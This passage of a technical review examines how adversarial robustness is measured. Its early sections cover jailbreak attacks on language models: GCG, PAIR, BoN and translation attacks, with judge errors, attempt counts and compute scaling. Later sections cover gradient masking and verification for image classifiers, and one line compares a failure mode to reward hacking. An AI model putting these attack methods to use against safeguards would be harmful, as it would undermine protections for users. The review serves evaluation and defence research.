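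DAT's result against Inpainting probably overstates its robustness. The same method generated its training prompts and the test prompts, and StrongREJECT both selected the training prompts and scored the test, although the test requests came from a different benchmark. Fluency alone doesn't explain the weakness of the older defences, because PAIR also writes fluent prompts and succeeded on at most 15% of requests against the CAT, LAT and MixAT models. Testing PAIR with 1,000 attempts would help to show whether the difference came from its prompts or from the number of attempts.

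### Attack compute against training compute

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, mostly avoided needing a judge by turning language models into classifiers, such as spam filters. An attack succeeds if it changes a correct answer to a wrong one. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and some Qwen2.5 models, on six classification tasks and one task with free-form replies. All the attacks insert tokens into the text. GCG uses gradients to choose the tokens, BEAST searches for them without gradients, and the weakest attack picks them at random.

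Each round of adversarial training consisted of attacking the current model, adding 200 new attacked examples to a pool, and training on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%.

More computation steadily helped the attacker, even against adversarially trained models. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of the computation of the model's original training succeeded about half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the original training computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. A success rate therefore applies only to the attack budget at which it was measured, much like an image classifier's accuracy at a single ε.

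To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computation the defender spent on adversarial training, both on logarithmic scales. A straight line with slope s on such a plot means that

attack compute ∝ (training compute)ˢ

With a slope of 0.5, if a defender uses four times as much compute, the attacker needs only twice as much. Every slope measured for Pythia on the spam task was below 1, so the attacker gains if both sides double their compute. Larger models took more compute to attack for a given amount of adversarial training, and if that trend continued, defence could eventually require less compute than attack. This prediction extrapolates from classifiers that are small by current standards.

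The study also tested how well training against one attack protects models from another. Training against GCG protected models of every size from BEAST. Training against random tokens gave less protection from GCG. It lowered GCG's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, and large models benefited less.

Moving the inserted tokens mattered more than changing the search method. The models had been trained against attacks that added tokens at the end of the text. When GCG inserted its tokens 90% of the way through instead, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When it put them at the start, no model resisted reliably, though the team had the resources for only one training run for that test. As with Inpainting, the trained models had learned to resist a narrower set of inputs than their scores suggested. A paper that reports success against an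 adversarially trained language model should describe the attacks used to train the model, including where they placed their tokens.

### Judges that disagree

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon et al., 2026) tested eight attacks on three models and scored them in three ways. An attack that translates requests into less common languages had a mean success rate of 96.0% when any reply without a listed refusal phrase counted as a success. When a language model scored how specific and convincing the replies were, the rate was 2.7%, and the attack fell from first place to last. The researchers read 50 of one model's replies to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

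Using the same judge throughout does not make two success rates comparable. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example with two models that an attack truly breaks half the time. The judge is right about 80% of replies from each. On one model it catches 76% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, which gives a measured rate of 46%. On the other the figures are 90% and 30%, and the measured rate is 60%. The same problem arises between two attacks on one model if one of them produces garbled replies that confuse the judge.

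It is harder to measure how often judges err under attack. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 replies from four models under several attacks, and four common judges agreed with them only slightly more often than chance. However, the sample included only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, so it left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The judges would do better on an ordinary mix of replies, but the result is still a reason for caution about attacks that generate thousands of replies and keep the highest-scoring one.

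The paper corrects for false alarms by multiplying an attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved BoN from the highest success rate to the lowest. Collecting several flagged replies for each request also helps. If precision is 30%, one flagged reply has a 30% chance of being truly harmful, while five have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of including at least one that is. This assumes the judge's errors are independent, but a judge that misclassifies one reply to a request may well misclassify the next. Adding more judges doesn't reliably fix this, because sometimes nearly all of them make the same mistake.

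### Attempts, settings and computation

Most papers count a request as broken if any attempt succeeds, so more attempts raise the success rate even if the attack is no better. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. For p = 1%, this chance is 1% with one attempt and 98% with 392.

Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from a published comparison in which GCG scored 31% and another attack scored 89% on the same model. The other attack used the best of 392 replies to each request, while GCG had only one reply. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent each unaltered request 50 times to Llama 2 7B and reached 83%. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on that model, with a somewhat different judge. A new attack that allows many attempts should therefore have to beat repeating the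 unaltered request the same number of times.

Nguyen and colleagues showed that changing how many replies and parallel searches attacks are allowed can reverse their ranking. On one model, an attack that rewrites requests led a fictional-scenario attack by 32 points under the original settings. When they limited both attacks to five replies and cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points.

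An attack's success rate also depends on details of the software. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B in six reasonable set-ups, and its success rate ranged from 47% to 85%. The lowest rate came from leaving out the system message, the hidden instructions that precede a conversation. With a system message, the rate still ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on the conversation format, numerical precision and the filter for forbidden tokens. *AdversariaLLM* warns that an adversarially trained model may look robust with the system message used in its training and less so with another.

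The toolbox also corrects a fault specific to text attacks. Some token sequences that an attack finds are impossible to type, because the software that splits text into tokens would split the same text differently. *AdversariaLLM* examined 3,000 GCG runs and found that 94% of them contained impossible sequences that earlier filters had missed. If these sequences are left in, the results include attacks that no user could carry out. Other token-handling errors weakened attacks, and the corrections together raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models.

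Attacks that make the same number of attempts can use very different amounts of computation. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured the computation each attack needed to break half the requests. Against a base model without safety training, GCG, PAIR and a template-based attack all reached 100% success within ten steps, but they needed 59.3, 11.2 and 9.2 trillion operations per request respectively. Measuring computation can therefore distinguish attacks that succeed equally often on an undefended model, as measuring the smallest successful change does for attacks on images. *AdversariaLLM* counts the computation used to find a prompt separately from the computation used to sample replies, because GCG uses mostly the first and BoN mostly the second.

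Ehghaghi and colleagues also found that safety training can change how attacks compare with one another. After one model received extra safety training by reinforcement learning, PAIR's success rate fell from 98% to 75%, while GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. The effectiveness of a defence can also vary across models. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that paraphrasing incoming prompts cut attack success from 45% to 5% on one model but did not reduce it on another, although the second result relies on a simple rule-based judge.

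### Why there is no AutoAttack for language models

*All you need to break LLMs* argues that no counterpart to AutoAttack exists for jailbreaks. Such an attack would have to work without access to the weights, since the most capable models are closed. It would have to adapt to its target, including systems that add separate filters to the model, and transfer across models and requests. It would also have to elicit replies that are actually harmful, with little computation or manual work. According to the paper, each existing method meets only some of these requirements.

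Attacks tailored to a defence can be strong. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve recent defences, most with success rates above 90%. But tailoring takes skill and time, and two teams may tailor their attacks differently, so the results don't give a standard score.

*All you need to break LLMs* proposes an automated attack that learns from a judge's scores. It outperformed the other attacks on models defended with CAT, LAT and circuit breakers. The same judge also evaluates the attack, which could therefore learn to fool it, so the team checked the results with a second judge and human labels. The attack still outperformed Inpainting, although only one person, an author of the paper, did the labelling. The attack is also weaker when transferred between models of very different robustness, and retraining it for each target makes it a less uniform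 test than AutoAttack.

A jailbreak leaderboard would need an agreed judge, threshold and number of attempts, as well as a standard attack, for its scores to be comparable across papers.

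## When the benchmark and the target are the same defence

Researchers trust adversarially trained models because attacks have failed to break them, but they also rate attacks by how well those attacks break these models. If a model withstands the standard attacks only because they search badly for adversarial examples, the model will look robust and the attacks will look close to the best possible.

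### One score, two unknowns

An image that survives an attack either has no adversarial example within the limit or has one that the attack missed. Hence

measured accuracy = true robust accuracy + missed share

where the missed share is the share of images in the second group. One measurement gives only the sum. Two very different networks can have the same score:

| | True robust accuracy | Missed share | Measured accuracy |
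|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 50% | 5% | 55% |
| Network 2 | 10% | 45% | 55% |

A second attack may not reveal the difference in robustness between the networks. If it lowers both scores to 52%, the missed shares fall to 2% and 42%, and the networks still look equally robust.

Uesato and colleagues express this gap, a network's obscurity to an attack, as

obscurity(θ, f) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, f)

θ is the network's weights and f is the attack. L is the average loss on the worst permitted images, and L̂ is the average loss on the images the attack finds. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the obscurity is the missed share.

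Nobody can compute L for a large network, so people train and choose networks by L̂. They can lower L̂ by lowering L, which makes the network more robust, or by raising the obscurity, which only makes its adversarial examples harder to find. Both count equally towards the score, and the second can be much easier. Uesato and colleagues point out that anyone can deprive an attacker of gradients, without removing any adversarial examples, by replacing a network's output probabilities with only the top label.

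### Label leaking

The circularity is greatest when a network is trained and tested on the same attack. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained ImageNet networks on one-step attacks. A network trained on one of these attacks, FGSM, classified attacked images more accurately than unaltered ones, even though an attack should lower accuracy.

The table gives accuracy at four perturbation limits, measured in brightness levels. The least-likely-class attack moves the image toward the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, so it doesn't need the true label.

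| Training attack | Test attack | Clean | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Least likely class, one step | The same | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |
| Least likely class, one step | Least likely class, repeated steps | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

Kurakin and colleagues call the effect in the first row label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to choose its change, and the change is so simple that a network can learn to recognise it. On the two-pixel classifier from the start of the report, FGSM shifts every cat image by (−8, +8) and every dog image by (+8, −8). A network that could detect the shift could classify the image correctly without using any features of the animal.

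The effect disappeared when the attack took repeated steps or did not use the true label, presumably because the changes were then harder to predict. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) qualifies this explanation by reporting the same effect without true labels. It suggests that on a network trained on one-step attacks, a small step along the gradient can lower the loss instead of raising it.

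If accuracy under attack is higher than clean accuracy, the test is certainly faulty, but lower accuracy is only weak evidence that the test is sound. An older MNIST network leaked 79 labels out of 10,000, and nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than the leak prevented. The accuracy in the second row of the table also looks plausible, at a few points below the clean figure, but the third row shows that nearly all of it was missed share. At a limit of 8, repeated steps left accuracy at 3.0%, compared with 1.8% on a network with no adversarial training.

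### How training can spoil its own attack

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explain why one-step training goes wrong. With FGSM in the inner loop, training minimises the loss on the images that FGSM produces. A sufficiently flexible network can do this in two ways:

- It can become robust, so that no permitted change raises the loss much. FGSM's images then have a low loss because every nearby image does.
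- It can bend its loss near each training image so that the gradient points in a useless direction. FGSM's images then have a low loss although much worse images lie nearby.

Both count as perfect solutions to the training problem. Tramèr and colleagues call the second one degenerate.

As an example of the degenerate solution, suppose that brightening a certain pixel by eight levels would greatly raise the loss, but that within half a level of the original image, the loss falls as the pixel gets brighter. FGSM uses only the slope at the original image, so it darkens the pixel by eight levels and produces a harmless image.

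Tramèr and colleagues tested an Inception v3 network that Kurakin's team had trained on the one-step least-likely-class attack. Across 1,000 test images, the one-step attack reached an average of 19% of the highest loss an iterative attack found on an ordinary network, and 7% on the hardened one. For Inception-ResNet v2, the figures were 17% and 8%. The hardened Inception's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10), so its loss was not simply flatter.

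The table gives error rates at a perturbation limit of 16/256. The fourth attack moves the input half the permitted distance in a random direction, which takes it out of any wrinkle in the loss surface, before computing a gradient.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Inception v3 trained on the one-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One gradient step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
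| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The hardened network seems almost invulnerable when tested with the one-step attack used to train it, but images made on a different network, without any access to this one, fool it more often than that attack does with full access. A random first step also helps an attacker more than a step along the gradient at the original image.

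Training had made the attack itself worse, rather than merely letting the network memorise what the attack's images look like. One-step images made on this network were weak against other networks too. They raised the error rate of an ordinary Inception v4 to 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for images made on the ordinary Inception v3. Tramèr and colleagues compare this effect to reward hacking, in which an AI agent gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

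Adding the random step to the training attack did not solve the problem. An MNIST network trained that way kept more than 90% accuracy under the attack with the random step, but only 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD. Ensemble adversarial training helped more, raising the ratio for Inception v3 from 7% to 13% or 18%, depending on which other networks supplied training images. These models still failed against attacks that took repeated steps with full access to the model.

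### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training remains tempting because it is fast. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM in about 12 minutes, while PGD training with the same speed-ups took 69. They also named one-step training's characteristic failure, catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses its robustness partway through training.

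"Fast is better than free" tested its networks using PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, at a limit of 8/255. The network trained with FGSM starting from the original image had 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under PGD. The one trained with FGSM starting from a random point nearby had 85.32% and 44.01%, so the failure could not be detected from clean accuracy.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed a network through the collapse, which came around the 23rd pass through the training data:

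| | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 43.5% | 40.1% |
| After | 86.7% | 0.0% |

The two terms in the measured accuracy can be separated here because, after the collapse, PGD broke essentially every image. The true robust accuracy was therefore about zero, and essentially all of the 86.7% was missed share. Someone who monitored training with FGSM alone would have seen the measured accuracy double when the network lost its robustness.

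Andriushchenko and Flammarion trace the collapse to a loss of local linearity. FGSM finds the best attack if the gradient is the same everywhere within the limit. To measure how nearly this holds, they computed the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. It dropped sharply when the network collapsed.

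Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by giving the network more varied examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting PGD training to the corners of the permitted region, where FGSM's examples also lie. The restricted training gave 50.64% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so variety did not explain the benefit. They argue that a random start helps because it makes the average change shorter, and a gradient is a better guide over a short distance. Cutting FGSM's step from 8/255 to 7/255 worked about as well as the random start.

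With the random start, training worked up to a limit of 9/255, but at 10/255 the networks again ended with 0% accuracy under PGD. A training recipe that passes a strong test at the usual 8/255 can therefore fail completely at a slightly larger limit.

Testing on new images does not expose the problem. In ordinary overfitting, a model does well on its training data and badly on other data. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes catastrophic overfitting as overfitting to the weak attack, and reports that accuracy under FGSM jumped on both training and test images. The same thing happened in training with a one-step version of DeepFool, so the problem is not limited to FGSM. ATA also trains and tests with a single attack, so it is at risk whenever that attack is weak.

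PGD training has the same circular structure, so Uesato and colleagues checked whether it had made a network's adversarial examples hard for PGD to find. They used SPSA, an attack that needs no gradients. It nudges every pixel up or down at random, compares the network's outputs and estimates from many trials how to change the pixels. SPSA left the network with 51% accuracy, compared with 47% for PGD, and succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. Uesato and colleagues call this result far from conclusive, but the one-step networks would have done badly on such a test. The circularity is a proven problem for one-step training, but so far only a minor one for PGD training.

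### Additions that fit the standard attack

A network can also become fitted to AutoAttack without being trained against it, if its designers choose between designs by their AutoAttack scores. Suppose one change raises a network's true robust accuracy by 0.5 points and another raises its missed share by 1.5 points. A designer who keeps the higher-scoring version will keep the second.

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, add an operation to networks that have already had adversarial training. It acts on each internal feature a, whose mean μ and standard deviation σ they measure on the training data:

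output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and a otherwise

If μ is 2, σ is 1 and α is 0.25, every value from 1.75 to 2.25 becomes 2, while 2.6 is unchanged. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the image, but an attacker can exploit them.

The operation also masks gradients, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge. Inside the band the output is constant, so its derivative is zero and gives an attack no direction to follow. They tried several values of α and chose the one that gave the highest accuracy under attack while leaving clean accuracy nearly unchanged. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under APGD rose from 73.87% without the operation to 74.74% at α = 0.25, then fell to 72.37% at α = 0.5. Such a search finds the α at which APGD is least effective, whether or not the network has become more robust.

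In *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Kang, Ding and colleagues added a different component, a layer that transforms a network's features by solving a differential equation, dz/dt = f(z), from time 0 to a final time T. Training encourages the features to lie near stable equilibrium points, where small disturbances die out. For example, if dz/dt = −(z − 1) and T = 5, a feature that an attacker has pushed from 1 to 1.2 comes out at about 1.001. In this example, the layer also shrinks the gradient available to an attack that backpropagates through it by the same factor, about 150.

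RobustBench lists both defences, with results from AutoAttack and from later attacks aimed at the added component:

| Addition | Base network | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, further attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural-ODE layer, on a 2021 network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

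In each case the addition appeared to help under AutoAttack, but the gain disappeared under a further attack. Against MeanSparse, that attack was APGD with a smooth approximation in place of the blocked derivative, a method Athalye and colleagues had used on non-differentiable defences. Against the neural-ODE layer, the testers attacked the base network with APGD and transferred the resulting images to the full model.

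It is less certain that the additions do harm. The base networks' figures are upper bounds too, and a stronger attack on the base network could close the 0.6-point gap in the first row. The gaps of more than two points in the other rows are less likely to close, because extra attacks on ordinary adversarially trained networks have rarely lowered AutoAttack's figure by more than a tenth of a point.

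Both teams had tried to rule out a false gain. Amini and colleagues ran the gradient-free Square Attack on a small network, and accuracy rose from 57.37% to 60.30% when they added the operation. But APGD had cut the same network's accuracy to 49.12% without the operation, so Square Attack was missing adversarial examples for at least eight percentage points of the inputs and was too weak to test such a small gain reliably. They also designed an adaptive attack that avoided changing features inside the band. Accuracy under this attack was 53.56%, still above the base network's 51.56%. Apparently the attack computed its gradients through the unmodified operation, which still blocked some of them.

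Kang and colleagues tested a version of their defence built on a TRADES network by transferring AutoAttack's images to it. They reported 57.76% accuracy, compared with 53.69% for TRADES alone. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, found a flaw in that test. AutoAttack returns the original image if the base network already misclassifies it or if the attack fails. TRADES misclassifies about 15% of clean images and withstands the attack on about 54%, so about 69% of the images in the test were unaltered. AutoAttack also stops as soon as an image is misclassified, and images that are only barely misclassified transfer poorly.

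Croce, Gowal and colleagues instead ran APGD for the full 100 steps on every image, using several losses. Accuracy fell to 52.2% on 1,000 images, compared with 53.9% for the TRADES network on its own. Transferring AutoAttack's images had left accuracy at 60.9%.

That study covered nine defences that do extra computation on each image they classify. All nine were less robust than their designers had reported, and four of them, including the neural-ODE layer, weakened an already robust base network. Another of those four made classification 407 times slower.

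On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list for L-infinity attacks, four of the 98 defended networks have a best-known accuracy more than two points below their AutoAttack score. Three are in the table above. The fourth is a k-WTA network, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Croce and colleagues, the leaderboard's organisers, lowered its accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%, largely by running Square Attack 30 times instead of once. All four contain a component that interferes with gradients. The true number may be higher, since few of the other networks have been tested with an attack designed for them. Still, the pattern suggests that AutoAttack's scores are much more reliable for plain adversarial training than for adversarial training with an unusual component added.

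### Attacks that suit one kind of defence

If researchers develop and compare attacks on a few public adversarially trained networks, they may keep methods that suit those networks and discard methods that would work better on others.

Testing only on the PGD-trained network would have ruled out attacks such as SPSA, which did worse than PGD there and needs far more computation. But SPSA was the attack that broke PixelDefend, which cleans up each image by a long optimisation before classifying it. An ordinary gradient attack is impractical against PixelDefend because the gradient vanishes over the many steps of the clean-up.

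Randomised defences provide more direct evidence. Diffusion-based purification adds random noise to an image and then uses an image-generating model to remove it, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes too. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) compared AutoAttack with PGD that averages its gradient over many random draws. PGD generally succeeded more often, and its lead grew as the defence used more noising steps. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) reports a similar result for defences that transform the image at random. AutoAttack did much worse than a simpler attack, even though AutoAttack also averaged over ten draws.

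*ADBM* (2024) gives a likely reason. APGD halves its step size when the loss stops rising, which makes sense if the network always gives the same output for the same image. If the output is random, the loss can fall by chance after a good step, so APGD may shorten its steps long before it has finished raising the loss. Plain PGD keeps its step size fixed, so it avoids this problem. The halving rule made APGD better on adversarially trained networks, but may make it worse on networks with random outputs.

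The choice of attack can change which defence appears more robust. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) found that adversarial training did better than purification under PGD with averaging, but purification did better under AutoAttack. If AutoAttack had been weaker by the same amount against both defences, their ranking would not have changed.

None of this contradicts what Croce and Hein claimed for AutoAttack. They offered its standard version for deterministic defences, and RobustBench excludes randomised ones. For deterministic defences, AutoAttack's fixed settings do not seem to be fitted to just a few networks, since they gave lower accuracies than the original papers reported for nearly all the models Croce and Hein tested, by more than 30 points in eight cases. But people also apply the test more widely. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*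 (2026), which presents another kind of defence, describes AutoAttack as the current standard tool.

The measured reversals in attack rankings are much smaller between adversarially trained networks. When Scionis and colleagues compared their ensemble with AutoAttack, each was stronger on some networks, often by half a point or less. An attack developed on such networks will probably do well on similar ones, but its rank there is weak evidence of how it will rank against defences that work differently. Tramèr and colleagues, who broke thirteen defences in a 2020 study, concluded that no single strategy would have been enough for all of them and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

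### Which conclusions survive

Someone who only wants to rank two attacks on one network does not need to know its true robust accuracy, R. If attack A misses a share m_A of the images and attack B misses m_B, the difference between their scores is

(R + m_B) − (R + m_A) = m_B − m_A

and R cancels. If A leaves 55% accuracy and B leaves 58%, A has found adversarial examples for three more images in every hundred, whether R is 50% or 10%. This is the best defence of using adversarially trained networks as a yardstick, and it holds even if the network is far less robust than people believe.

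R also matters for claims about how close an attack is to the best possible. Suppose the network classifies 85% of unaltered images correctly, so A has broken 30 images in every hundred. If R is 50%, only 35 were breakable and A broke 86% of them. If R is 10%, 75 were breakable and A broke 40% of them. Scoring attacks relative to a pool of attacks does not solve this, because adversarial examples that every attack in the pool misses do not lower any attack's score.

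The ranking of attacks on a network can also depend on how that network was trained. On the ordinary Inception v3, two gradient steps beat a random step followed by one gradient step, 86.3% to 80.0%. On the network trained against the one-step attack, the random step followed by one gradient step won, 64.8% to 58.3%. Both rankings are correct for their own network, but the second partly reflects which attack the training had weakened. Similarly, a new attack that narrowly beats PGD on a PGD-trained network may owe part of its lead to the network's training. The SPSA result suggests this advantage is small, though it comes from one network and one rival attack.

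Evidence that a defence is weak still holds in full, because each adversarial example is an input the network gets wrong, however the attacker found it. So 73.10% is a valid upper bound on the robust accuracy of the first MeanSparse network, even if the attack that produced it works on nothing else.

Claims that one defence is more robust than another are the most vulnerable to error, because the share of successful attacks that the benchmark misses does not cancel out between different networks. These claims are most doubtful when adding a component to a robust network raises its score by a few points. MeanSparse and the neural-ODE layer raised AutoAttack scores by 1.0 to 4.7 points, but in all three leaderboard cases, attacks aimed at the added component brought accuracy below the base network's score.

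## Checks that do not rest on adversarial training alone

A network's measured accuracy under attack includes both its true robust accuracy and the share of images whose adversarial examples the attack missed. To separate the two, an experimenter needs outside information, such as a proof that an image has no adversarial example within the limit, or a network in which every image is known to have one.

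### Exact answers from a verifier

A verifier is a program that proves facts about a network's output for every input in a region. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) uses a verifier called Reluplex to find the smallest change to an image that makes a network give it a chosen wrong label. For any distance δ, Reluplex either proves that no image within δ of the original gets that label or returns one that does.

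The search starts from an adversarial example made with Carlini and Wagner's attack. If that example differs from the original image by 0.042, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the verifier next checks a distance of 0.021. If it proves that no adversarial example exists within that distance, the smallest change lies between 0.021 and 0.042, and the search continues from the midpoint until the interval is shorter than 0.001.

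The team trained two small MNIST networks of the same design, one normally and one with the method of Mądry and colleagues. For each of ten images, they targeted each of the nine wrong digits, which gave 90 runs per network. The table gives the results under the L-infinity norm for the runs that the verifier finished.

| Network | Finished runs | Mean change, attack | Mean change, smallest possible | Mean improvement over the attack |
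|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |

The attack fell short of the optimum by about 12% on both the adversarially trained network and the ordinary one. If adversarial training had only hidden adversarial examples from gradient attacks, the gap should have been much larger on the adversarially trained network. Carlini and colleagues therefore found no sign that this network had overfitted to PGD, the attack used in training. This evidence is indirect, because the attack they measured was not PGD.

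The proven distances are more direct evidence. On the 35 runs that finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the smallest adversarial change from 0.039 to 0.165 on average, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can overturn this result for these images. In seven of the 35 runs, however, the smallest change shrank, by 12.8% on average.

The 12% average also includes some large misses. In many runs, the smallest change was 30% or 40% below the one the attack found. For one handwritten 9 on the hardened network, the attack was 21% to 47% from the optimum, depending on the target digit. The gradient steps had started in the wrong direction, and random starts did not help much. Misses this large can affect the result of a test with a fixed limit. If an image needs a change of 0.28 and the attack finds only one of 0.40, a test at 0.30 wrongly counts the image as robust.

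These networks had fewer than 100 hidden units, and the averages exclude runs that timed out. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence that fails on large networks will probably fail on small ones too, so testing on small networks can expose it. A defence that passes the small test may still fail on larger networks.

Later verifiers are more capable. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) computed the exact adversarial accuracy of an MNIST classifier at a perturbation limit of 0.1. The verifier found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the images and proved that the rest had none. It also found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient attack did on every kind of network tested.

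Verification time depends mostly on the network's ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit's input stays positive, or stays negative, under every permitted change, the verifier can treat the unit as linear. Otherwise it has to consider both cases, and 20 such units give about a million combinations. Tjeng and colleagues could verify networks with over 100,000 ReLUs because most of the units could be treated as linear.

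Exact verification is still slow. *FocusBranch* (2026) verifies networks against changes to a few pixels, with a time limit of 30 minutes per image for most networks. It settled 99.8% of cases at three pixels but 86.6% at five, and it tested the largest network only at three. For now, someone with a new attack can train a small network by the same recipe as the reference model and compare the attack's results with a verifier's on that network.

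### Certified lower bounds

A faster kind of verifier computes a range for each of the network's outputs instead of an exact answer. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the image has no adversarial example within the limit. The share of images that pass is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, so

missed share ≤ measured accuracy − proven accuracy

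The provably robust network on RobustBench has 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and 32.24% certified accuracy, so AutoAttack missed at most 0.40 points, or 40 images. The network's clean accuracy is 44.73%, so an attack could break at most 12.49 points. AutoAttack broke 12.09 points, which is at least 96.8% of what could be broken.

RobustBench lists no proven figure for the adversarially trained network at the top of its leaderboard. Bounds for such networks tend to be loose because the ranges are computed for each unit separately, without accounting for how units depend on each other. Suppose two units always output the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the computed range is −1 to 1. This error can grow with each layer.

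Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, explain the difference in terms of the loss:

loss on the attack's images ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from the ranges

Adversarial training lowers the loss that an attack finds, but it doesn't keep the certified upper bound on the worst-case loss close to that value. Certified training lowers the upper bound itself, which makes the network easier to verify but often less accurate on unaltered images. The best current methods combine the two. Melis and colleagues do this by also training the network to imitate an adversarially trained one.

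Proofs for PGD-trained networks can fall far short of the usual perturbation limits. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) tested one such network, with 311,000 units, at a limit of 1/500, about a sixteenth of 8/255. Simple ranges verified none of 768 images, while the paper's more precise method verified 651.

The 0.40-point bound therefore applies to a network unlike the usual reference models. It shows that AutoAttack can come very close to the optimum, but training a network to be easy to verify may also make near-optimal attacks easier to find. A certified network is most useful for catching errors. If a new attack reports success on an image that a verifier has proved safe, either the attack has exceeded the perturbation limit or one of the programs has a bug.

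### Planted adversarial examples

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test attacks on networks that are too large to verify. They alter the network so that every test image has a known adversarial example, then check whether the attack finds one. For each image, the test works as follows:

1. Draw 999 random points inside the permitted region around the image, and one point at a corner of the region, where every colour value has changed by the full ε.
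2. Run these points and the original image through the whole network except its last layer, and record the features that come out.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the corner point and one for everything else. If the layer cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the attack on the altered network, starting from the original image. The corner point is an adversarial example by construction, so a good attack should succeed.

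The attack's score is the share of images on which it succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95. The baseline is an attack that only tries 400 random points. If the baseline scores nearly as well, the test is too easy to be informative.

The team applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences. Stronger attacks have shown that all thirteen defences are much weaker than reported. Eleven of the evaluations failed the test. In one of them, the attack found the planted example for only 4% of images. The team then discovered that the code let part of the network change during the attack. Fixing this and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the 4% to 100% and reduced the defence's accuracy from 60.15% to about 1%.

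Two flawed evaluations passed the test. One ran a sound attack with the wrong labels. It moved images away from the network's prediction instead of the true class, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test cannot detect this error because the altered network makes no mistakes on unaltered images. The other evaluated Zhang and Wang's defence. Random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time in that case, and the team could not make the test harder.

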